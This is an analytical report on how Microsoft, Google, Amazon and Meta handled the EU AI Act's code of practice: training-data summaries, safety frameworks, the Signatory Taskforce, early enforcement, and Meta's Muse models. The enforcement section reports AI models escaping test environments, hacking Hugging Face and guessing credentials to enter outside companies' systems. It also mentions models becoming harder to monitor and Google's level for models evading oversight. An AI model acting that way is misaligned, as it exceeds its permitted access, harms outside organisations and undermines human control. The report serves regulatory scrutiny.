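The European Commission has not said why the eight companies are no longer on its list, and the companies do not seem to have explained it either. They may have withdrawn, perhaps because enforcement was approaching. The Commission may also have removed companies that did not develop general-purpose models and had no realistic plans to. Some may still be signatories but no longer agree to be listed publicly. Removal by the Commission fits best, since none of the eight is known for a large model of its own, but this is only an inference.

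No major developer left. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are on every version of the list, as are OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

Meta is the best-known company that did not sign, because it announced its refusal. Apple and Nvidia, which also develop language models, are missing from the lists of signatories too. No Chinese company is listed either, as TechInformed noted in August 2025, although developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that Europeans can download.

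## What signatories and Meta disclosed in the first year, August 2025 to early August 2026

The companies' behaviour in the year before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties is some evidence of whether those that signed the code took more care to follow the law. The best test is the training-data summary, which companies must publish for each new model whether or not they signed the code.

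The code has no measure on these summaries, so a signatory that failed to publish one breached the Act but not the code. Still, signatories had just promised to follow a demanding guide to the Act, so it was reasonable to expect them to complete one of the Act's simpler forms.

### What the form asks for

The AI Office's template, published on 24 July 2025, is six pages long. The provider first identifies itself and the model and gives a rough size for each type of training data. It then answers questions about its sources: public datasets, data from third parties, pages collected by crawlers, data from its own users, and synthetic data generated by other models. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

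The form is not very demanding. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that the form has only three size bands for text, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens. That band includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a Hugging Face model with just 3 billion parameters. Companies are also asked whether they used a type of source but not how much of it, and nobody audits their answers.

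### New models without summaries

In December 2025 the think tank Open Future looked at three model families released since the duties began: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. All three companies had signed the code. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything they had published about the training data, which was one short passage each.

Google's passage, from the Gemini 3 Pro model card, lists the types of data it used, including crawled pages, licensed data and data from users of its products. It names no datasets or websites and gives no sizes. Open Future concluded that none of the three passages came close to the detail the template requires.

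The finding about Google is solid because readers can compare its passage with the template. But three prominent cases are too few to generalize from, and they provide no evidence about Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

Google had a partial excuse. In January 2026 it told the news site Euractiv that it was still working to understand the requirements, and OpenAI said much the same. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was also still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately. However, the template had been available for almost four months when Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and much smaller developers had completed it.

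Open Future suggested two other explanations. The companies may have been delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all trained on roughly the same data, namely everything publicly available online. The template includes a section for the domain names from which a company collected the most content, and nearly identical lists would make the overlap hard to deny.

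### The first grades

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and at Mozilla, was the first systematic assessment of such summaries. The researchers searched the web, developers' legal pages, model repositories and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summary from any of them. They then used an index of open-source models to look for other developers.

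By 20 January 2026 they had found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, Poland's SpeakLeash and Bria AI, which makes image-generating models. They also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the summary the Act requires.

The researchers divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. Each check scored 1 if the answer was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and important questions counted for more. They combined the results into two percentages and gave each a letter grade. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" covers whether people such as copyright holders can find it, understand it and act on it.

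The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 did worst by a wide margin, with 33% (a D) and 25% (an F). Microsoft left out whole sections, including the one on user data. When asked about its use of public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The F is a harsh grade for a document that Microsoft does not have to produce until August 2027. The researchers also treated optional fields as mandatory, to reward companies that volunteered more information, so a company can lose points without breaking the law. But Microsoft's answer about personal data would be poor under any scoring system.

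Finding nothing from Meta is not evidence of a breach either, because Llama 4, its most recent large model at the time, has the same deadline. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article by the same three authors in Tech Policy Press, named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that had failed to publish a summary they owed, but did not accuse Meta. It said the missing summaries raised doubts about whether some large developers were willing to keep the commitments they made by signing the code.

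Amazon was not among the six companies the researchers checked first, so their search says little about it.

### The rush before enforcement

In July 2026, Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, now including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro had therefore appeared by then, up to eight months after the model's release.

A few weeks later, on 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a much higher number: 39 summaries, of which the lab had evaluated 38. The lab thought another 20 models should have had one. Part of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since the lab described the documents as very hard to find and came across Google's page more or less by accident. But it also said many providers had published around the date enforcement began.

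The timing fits Open Future's theory that companies were stalling. Google signed the code but did not publish a proper summary for Gemini 3 at launch. The approach of fines explains why so many summaries appeared in the summer of 2026 better than signing the code does.

Most of the summaries were mediocre. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab found the same faults in many of them:

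- Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained.
- No company listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for the main ones.
- Some used wording that committed them to nothing. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.
- Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differed considerably.

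The companies left out the lists of websites, the one item that would show how similar their training data is. This omission is consistent with Open Future's other theory. The companies may also have feared lawsuits from the owners of those sites.

The lab has kept its results up to date on the page AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models as lacking one. Its results for the four companies include some models released after August:

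| Company | Signed the code | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 8 | C+ (Phi-4: D) | C to F | 1 |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

Meta's grades are slightly lower than Amazon's and Google's, but the lab did not list any Meta model as missing a summary. Google had the most missing summaries, with 14. It also releases many models, and some of the 14 may be refined versions that do not need a separate summary. Others, such as the video generator Veo 3.1, are clearly separate products.

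Microsoft deserves some credit for another 12 summaries that are not in the table, which the lab was still evaluating. Several are for old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not yet due.

Across the whole list, whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its grade. Anthropic signed the entire code, but most of its summaries have the same grades as Meta's. Nvidia did not sign, but its best summary scored higher than Google's on both measures. xAI rejected the transparency and copyright chapters and did about as well as Mistral, which accepted them. The highest grades went to small developers that are unusually open about their data. Some of them, such as France's Pleias, signed the code, while others, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, did not.

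The comparison between Meta and the other three rests on little evidence. Meta is a single company, and it differs from the others in many ways besides refusing to sign the code. It also released its first new model late in the first year, when enforcement was months away, whereas Google had to decide in November what to publish. The grades measure how well a company filled in a form, since outsiders can't check the answers against the training data.

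### What Meta published

Meta's first large model after its refusal was Muse Spark, which it placed on the EU market on 8 April 2026. The earliest training-content summary the lab could find for it was a second version dated 8 July, so it is unclear whether Meta published one on time. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Meta's image generator, Muse Image, is dated 6 July, one day before the model's release in the EU. By its own dates, Meta met the deadline for that model.

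Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is the best public evidence of how Meta proposes to comply without the code. In it, Meta answered "No" to the template's question about whether the provider has signed a code of practice with commitments on copyright opt-outs.

The next question in the template is what the provider did to respect opt-outs, including which technical methods it obeyed. This was the obvious place for Meta to describe an alternative to the code's copyright chapter, but it wrote only that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on a website for developers, and that it may update the site. Elsewhere in the form, it described its crawlers as "designed to respect standard web protocols", without naming robots.txt or any other protocol.

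Meta was more forthcoming about user data, disclosing that it had trained Muse Spark on people's interactions with the model and on data from Facebook and Instagram. According to Maynard, Meta answered "yes" to all six of the form's main questions about sources, while Google answered only three and Microsoft sometimes wrote prose where the form called for a yes or no.

But Meta gave few details in its answers. It named no public datasets, crawlers or websites in the form. When asked which models had generated its synthetic data, it referred to "a collection of generative AI models". It used the same sentence to describe its text, its images and video, and its audio.

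AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the summary 54% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. The section on user data scored highest, with 86% and 100%, while the section on synthetic data scored 16% and 0%. In its notes, the lab once calls the model by the name of a Microsoft product, which suggests that the evaluators worked quickly, but the summary itself supports their criticism.

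Meta completed the required form and referred readers to its own web pages for the rest. This was less informative than EU legislators probably intended, but the signatories did something similar.

Meta continued to disclose information voluntarily. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), an academic index, lists Meta, Google and Amazon among seven companies that submitted reports on their main models. Microsoft was not among the 13 companies in the index.

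### Changes to safety frameworks

Microsoft provides the clearest sign that the code affected a company's policies. It revised its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026 and said in the change log that the revision followed the completion of the EU code and of new laws in New York and California.

The revised framework adds two risks from the code's mandatory list, loss of control and harmful manipulation, although Microsoft had asked the drafters to remove manipulation from that list.

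Microsoft also now tests any model that falls under the rules for frontier models in laws such as the AI Act, instead of relying on its old threshold of 10^26 operations. This change follows from the law, so Microsoft would have had reason to make it even if it had not signed the Code.

The framework describes four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and what Microsoft must do at each. It has no levels for the added risks, loss of control and manipulation, so the public version lacks some of the measurable levels that the code requires. Microsoft wrote that it was still researching how to test for these two risks and decide what is acceptable.

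Microsoft also kept more discretion over outside evaluators than the code gives signatories. Microsoft staff outside the model's development team decide whether to involve these evaluators, who sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has already run. The revision is looser than the original in one respect. Microsoft still runs a first round of tests at least every six months, but it repeats a model's in-depth assessment only if the model's risks change materially.

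Google revised its framework in April 2026. The version history in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not mention the code, but several changes bring the document closer to it. Google raised its recommended security for models with certain dangerous capabilities to a level that would protect them against insiders and non-government attackers, which is roughly the code's minimum. It also defined frontier models in language very similar to the AI Act's, as models that "display significant generality" and have "high-impact capabilities".

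Google also added a lower set of warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels. One applies when a model has enough situational awareness, and enough ability to evade basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally. Google had previously treated this area, which overlaps with the code's loss-of-control risk, as exploratory.

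These similarities do not prove that the code caused the changes. Google had already revised its framework twice, and the California law also applies to Google.

Some parts of the framework remain much weaker than the code. The new governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not specify who makes the final decision. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment, but considered the update an improvement overall. Google also still promises only to "aim" to inform governments about dangerous models.

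Meta published a safety report for Muse Spark, based on a policy called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, a machine-written summary, Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks, added safeguards and checked that they worked before releasing the model. The report also covers attempts to get around the safeguards and whether the model could detect that it was being tested. If this account is accurate, Meta reported publicly on some of the matters that the code requires signatories to report to the AI Office.

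In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, graded eight companies on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta received one of the lowest grades. So did xAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter. Few grades for any company were above a C.

### What only the AI Office can see

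Blankvoort and colleagues note that companies meet most of their obligations through confidential documents. The public therefore cannot tell, for example, whether Google sent a complete safety report when it released Gemini 3, or whether Microsoft's unredacted framework contains the risk levels missing from the published version.

Meta's public summary of its alternative to the code is brief, and it too leaves unclear how much the company told the AI Office. Meta may have provided the detailed comparison of its own measures with the code's that the Commission suggests, or almost nothing.

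If signing the code improved any company's safety practices, the evidence may well be in documents that only officials have read. The training-data summary is a good test of whether companies met a public deadline, but it cannot show how carefully they tested their models.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories, unlike Meta, can also join the Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the regulator, the AI Office. Joining is optional, but Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most signatories did.

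Members may comment on guidance documents and hear from officials about what the regulator expects. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year, and members can ask for more. It has published the rules of procedure and a list of members, and it promised general summaries of the meetings without commercial secrets. The group is modelled on a similar one for the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

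The taskforce has met far more often than the minimum. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it was set up and two weeks before enforcement began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that officials explained their views on several parts of the code.

One topic at the July meeting was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its approach to safety if competitors have already released models that may be unsafe. The AI Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Under a related provision in Google's framework, the company may consider, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, whether other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, its own release would add little risk. The AI Office's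 guidance gave Google reason to use that argument sparingly.

Taskforce members learn early how officials interpret the code and can object before that interpretation becomes guidance. But they have no known power to make decisions, and their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations, which are also open to Meta.

Meta can also talk to the AI Office directly, and the taskforce may consult outsiders. Meta is still at a disadvantage, because its competitors are helping to interpret a code that officials may also use to judge Meta. Civil-society groups and rights holders, who complained of poor access during the drafting, are not on the taskforce either.

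The July meeting also covered what signatories must tell rights holders about their web crawlers. They must publish information about the crawlers and how they respond to robots.txt. They must also let rights holders sign up for automatic notices when this information changes, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Meta's developer website already covers part of this by providing information about its crawlers. But Meta's Muse Spark summary, updated nine days before the meeting, did not mention any way for rights holders to learn of changes to that site.

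## Enforcement since August 2026 and Meta's new models

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had applied to model makers for a year. The AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks later. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal investigation under these rules. However, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code.

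### The Commission's powers and staff

The AI Office will usually begin with a request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and may fine the company if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

If the answers do not give the Commission enough information to judge whether a provider complies, it may test the model itself. It may also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. For these tests it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the results give it serious grounds for concern, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or recall the model and, as a last resort, fine the provider.

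Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, described draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years in total. If the period began on 1 January 2027 and officials took such a step three years later, the Commission would have until the start of 2035, and further steps could extend the deadline only to the start of 2037. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The rules would apply to both Google and Meta.

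Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people. The AI Office has other staff, and the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. Even so, the unit is small for checking the safety work of several of the world's richest companies.

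The AI Office has taken some steps that could help. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models. The drafting chairs had recommended the whistleblower tool. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

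### The first requests for information

The enforcement powers took effect during a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google later each disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

Mätzler, writing for the privacy association IAPP, dates the first requests to 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described them to Euractiv that week.

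Some developers of what Virkkunen called "the most advanced" models had to explain how they protect those models, both online and physically. She said the main concern was how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access the developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after releasing it.

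The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

Mätzler describes the requests slightly differently. He says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that all recipients got a common set of questions. The two accounts are compatible if some companies received both sets. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model makers in the EU, so he has seen the supervision first-hand, but he also has a commercial interest in stressing how demanding it is.

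The questions about safety follow the code closely. One example is access for outside evaluators, which the code covers but Article 55 does not, so signatories already have an answer that a non-signatory like Meta lacks.

### Questions about the security incidents

On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their AI systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

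Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

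It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether it applied, since the models were undergoing tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main training run.

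Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might argue the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reading fits the word "development" in Article 55, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption if the model had never been on sale. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but lawmakers presumably meant planned trials, not a model that escapes from a closed test. The Court of Justice may have to decide, and its ruling would apply equally to Meta.

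### Complaints about speed and capacity

The Future Society and two other civil-society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders calling for full enforcement of the Act and the code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They said the Commission should follow up its requests with every power it has, including testing models, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

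They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computation a company has used or how a model scored in a test.

The Commission has answered publicly that it has the powers it needs and is using them. In Dublin in October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps". It does not appear to have responded directly to the criticism that the evaluation unit is too small.

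The complaint about speed is weak so far. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under it, against X, that December and fined the company two years later. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same pace.

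Enforcement that is fast by the standards of EU law may still be too slow for AI. Meta alone released at least four language models or new versions between August and October 2026, and a model involved in an incident will probably be obsolete two years later.

The complaint about capacity is stronger. To find out whether the results in a safety report are accurate, officials would have to repeat some of the tests, which takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. As of early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to test a model. Until it does, the Commission will mainly learn what companies are prepared to put in writing. Their answers have some value because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading one, but only if officials notice that it is misleading.

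### Whether signatories have had easier treatment

In 2025 the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and warned that companies like Meta might face more scrutiny. The first four months of enforcement provide little evidence that either has happened.

The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the August requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. Press coverage up to 6 December does not appear to have identified Meta as a recipient.

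OpenAI and Anthropic are the only named companies known to have received requests. Both signed the whole code, and OpenAI also joined the Signatory Taskforce, so signing does not protect a company from formal questions. The Commission had an obvious reason, unrelated to the code, to question them about the incidents.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that one of Google's Gemini models had found information online and guessed login details to enter three companies' systems. The model had treated the credentials as within the scope of the test. Google disclosed this on 18 September, three weeks before dpa-AFX reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but reports of those requests do not mention Google. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the code, so signing it cannot explain the difference. Google may have answered officials informally, or received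 questions that nobody has reported.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that one reason the Commission left some providers out of the August requests was that it had already had "very close" dialogue with them in recent months. By this account, officials chose recipients based on how much they already knew about each provider, and a provider could have kept them informed without signing the code.

In practice, this approach probably favours signatories, whose reports and taskforce meetings routinely keep officials informed. It is not publicly known whether Meta had similarly close talks with the AI Office.

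More than 30 companies received the copyright requests, but the Commission's list had only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine recipients were not on it. But the criteria Virkkunen gave are not directly connected to the code. Based on missing training-data summaries alone, Google was more likely than Meta to receive a request from the AI Office. Meta could still have received one if it had not answered informal questions about copyright.

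Mätzler's article gives some support to Meta's original complaint. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, that would hold non-signatories to the code itself, though Mätzler may have been using the chapters as a summary of the law.

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be the first real test of how far signing the code helps a company show compliance. The Commission would have to decide whether the company had followed the code and, if it had, whether that was enough to satisfy Article 55. There is no comparable public case about the "alternative adequate means" that Meta has to demonstrate.

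### Meta's Muse models

Meta's own products changed considerably during this period. Its Llama models had been open-weight, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, which people could use only through services that Meta controlled. Since then it has kept its most capable models closed and published the parameters of less capable ones:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
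| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Glimmer | August | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed at release, later plans undecided |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October | Published |

Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta derived from Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

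Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasted this with a recent podcast in which Mark Zuckerberg suggested it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

### Which models Meta offers in the EU

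Muse Spark has been on the EU market since April. The position of Meta's later models is less clear.

Muse Wonder had a narrow release. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) lists three ways to use it: an interface for software developers, a product called Muse Code, and the paid version of Meta's Muse agent, an app that carries out tasks for its user. Meta does not appear to have said whether developers in the EU can use the first two. If they can, Muse Wonder is on the EU market and the Act's duties apply to it.

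The Muse agent had not reached the EU by October. Ogouchi (2026), in *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*, wrote that it was available only in the United States and Canada and that Europe would have to wait. Meta launched it in the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, on 24 November.

Meta has not been shown to have delayed the app because of the AI Act, and its reasons are not known. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, noted continuing concerns about what user data the agent may access, and EU privacy law is at least as likely an obstacle as the AI Act. The underlying models can be available where the app is not, as Muse Spark shows.

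Meta's open models are probably available in the EU. Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no geographical limits. Muse Spark Open can be downloaded from Hugging Face and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Nebius, a Dutch company, also hosts it. But its licence may not cover users in the EU. Llama 4's terms withheld the right to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, and Muse Spark Open is also multimodal.

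### Whether the Muse models carry systemic risk

Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers any Muse model to have systemic risk under the Act. It may have notified the Commission that a model would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, but such a notice does not have to be public.

The Commission's formula gives a rough idea of where Muse Spark Open stands. Only 42 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so that is the number to use. To reach the threshold, Meta would have needed to train it on

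10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 40 trillion. That is a very large amount of text, but a plausible one for a leading developer. Fine-tuning and private synthetic data add to the total, so the model could be on either side of the line. Glimmer would have needed about 56 trillion tokens, four times as many as Google used for the similarly sized Gemma 3, so it is probably below.

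For the closed models, Meta's own statements are a better guide. Wang said in September that Muse Spark 1.3 was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October Meta claimed, without publishing benchmark results, that Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Even so, a company that advertises a model as equal to the best would find it hard to persuade the Commission that it is not among the most advanced. If Meta offers Muse Wonder in the EU, it should expect the full set of duties to apply.

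Because the Act's open-source exemption is limited, publishing parameters would reduce Meta's paperwork only for Glimmer and perhaps Muse Spark Open, not for a frontier model. Some press coverage suggested instead that the decision to publish Muse Wonder's parameters would determine Meta's obligations under the Act.

### Closed models and the reasons for refusing

Meta may have refused to sign the Code in July 2025 because open-weight models are hard to monitor and recall. That difficulty no longer applies to its most capable models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Meta controls access to them, so it can monitor their use, improve their safeguards and switch them off, as Google can with Gemini, but it has still not signed.

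Despite the change, open weights may still have mattered to Meta in 2025, when Llama was open and Meta may not have known that it would close its next flagship model. Concern about open weights therefore explains the original refusal better than it explains why Meta has stayed out since April 2026.

Muse Spark Open partly revives the problem. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Further training can undo that safety training. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) describes software that Meta released with the model for further training, which also has many legitimate uses. Meta had reportedly found elevated chemical and biological risks in the original Muse Spark before it added safeguards.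 The risk from version 1.2 depends on how dangerous it would be without such safeguards.

If Muse Spark Open has systemic risk and is on the EU market, Article 55 requires Meta to assess that risk. A developer of open models might well prefer to choose its own method for doing so. However, Mistral has stayed with the code, and by October 2026 it had released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that competes with China's open-weight models.

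## What the four choices show about attitudes to binding outside rules

It is tempting to read the list of signatories as a list of companies that accept safety rules written and policed by outsiders, and Meta's absence as a rejection of such rules. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Signing the code cost a company something, so a signature was more than a gesture.
2. Signing cost the four companies about the same, so their different choices reflect different attitudes.
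3. The safety duties decided the choice, rather than copyright or a general dislike of EU regulation.
4. Microsoft, Google and Amazon therefore accept outside safety rules, and Meta does not.

The conclusion follows only if the three claims before it are true, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

### Whether signing was costly

A promise that requires no extra work or spending reveals little about a company's attitude to regulation, because a company that dislikes regulation can make it as easily as one that supports it. The code did commit signatories to work they might otherwise have avoided, such as sending the AI Office unredacted safety reports and looking for outside evaluators. But Meta, which did not sign, is also bound by the AI Act, and complying without the code costs money too. How much the four choices reveal therefore depends on the difference in cost between complying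 through the code and complying without it.

A company that cares only about expense will sign the code if complying through it costs less than complying by some other method. The cost of another method includes the work of designing and defending it and answering extra questions from the AI Office. Such a company has the same reason to sign whether it campaigned for the AI Act or would like the EU to repeal it.

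The Commission had tried to make signing less burdensome than refusing. On the day it confirmed the code, Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The early burden was also light, since enforcement was a year away and a signatory could leave at any time.

A signature from July 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a company welcomes outside rules. The fact that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were still signatories in September 2026 is slightly better evidence, because by then the Commission could impose fines and had begun sending formal questions, so a signature had practical consequences. Even then, signing may have been the less burdensome option.

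Meta's refusal is more informative, because it gave up the benefits of signing. Meta may have expected the AI Office to accept something less demanding than the code, or it may have valued its freedom from the code more than the Commission's goodwill. Either would suggest some resistance to these particular rules. But Meta may also have wanted to please the US government, which was attacking the code, and that motive would have little to do with safety.

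### Whether the cost was the same for all four

In July 2025, Meta was the only one of the four companies known to have an open-weight model that the Code's safety chapter was likely to cover. The chapter's rules on safeguards and recall are hardest to follow for such models. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was released in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Google and Microsoft had also published the parameters of some models, but Gemma 3 and Phi-4 were well below the threshold.

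The companies differed less in the copyright lawsuits they faced. Authors were suing Meta, but *The New York Times* had sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, and Google faced claims from authors and artists. Authors were also suing Anthropic, which signed the whole code. Lawsuits may have made Meta more cautious, but they did not stop other companies in a similar position from signing.

The work of complying also depends on how many models a company develops, because most of the work in the safety chapter recurs with each new systemic-risk model. That chapter meant the most work for Google, which develops its own frontier models and updates them often. It meant less for Microsoft and Amazon, which mainly sold access to models for which other developers were responsible. Google's signature is therefore better evidence that it was willing to accept the rules than Microsoft's or Amazon's.

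The benefits of signing also differed. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had European cloud customers to reassure. Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and gave Llama away, so a company with Google's attitude to regulation might still have refused to sign in Meta's position.

These differences explain part of Meta's choice in 2025, but they have mattered less since Meta closed its most capable models and began selling access to them.

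### Whether the safety duties decided the choice

The companies' public statements in July 2025 give little evidence that they objected to the code's safety requirements. Google and xAI both complained about copyright, and Meta did not name any specific measure.

Individual chapters are a better test of companies' attitudes than the whole code, because companies could sign some and reject the rules they objected to. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same and avoided all the code's copyright commitments, but it did not sign any chapter.

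Copyright alone therefore cannot explain Meta's refusal. Meta turned down even the safety chapter, which is the strongest evidence in the episode that it did not want to follow these safety rules under this supervisor.

Meta could still reply that it rejected the copyright chapter because of lawsuits, the safety chapter because of open weights, and the transparency chapter because it was not worth signing alone. This is possible, but a single objection to the code would be a simpler explanation than a separate reason for each chapter.

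A better reply is that Meta objected to how the rules were made. If the drafters had gone beyond the AI Act, signing even one chapter would have helped turn their additions into the standard for everyone. A company can hold this view and still accept the duties that lawmakers adopted. Kaplan's complaint about overreach fits this explanation, as does the Commission's later suggestion that non-signatories compare their measures with the code. But Meta has not published a safety policy for the EU that follows the Act closely and explains where it departs from the code. Such a policy would have made its objection much more convincing.

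Microsoft and Google both signed chapters they could have left out. Microsoft's own published models were too small to need the safety chapter, so by signing it the company accepted rules for models it had yet to release. This required little of Microsoft at the time, but it suggests that the company did not regard the safety duties as something to avoid. Google signed the copyright chapter after complaining about it for months.

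### State safety laws in the United States

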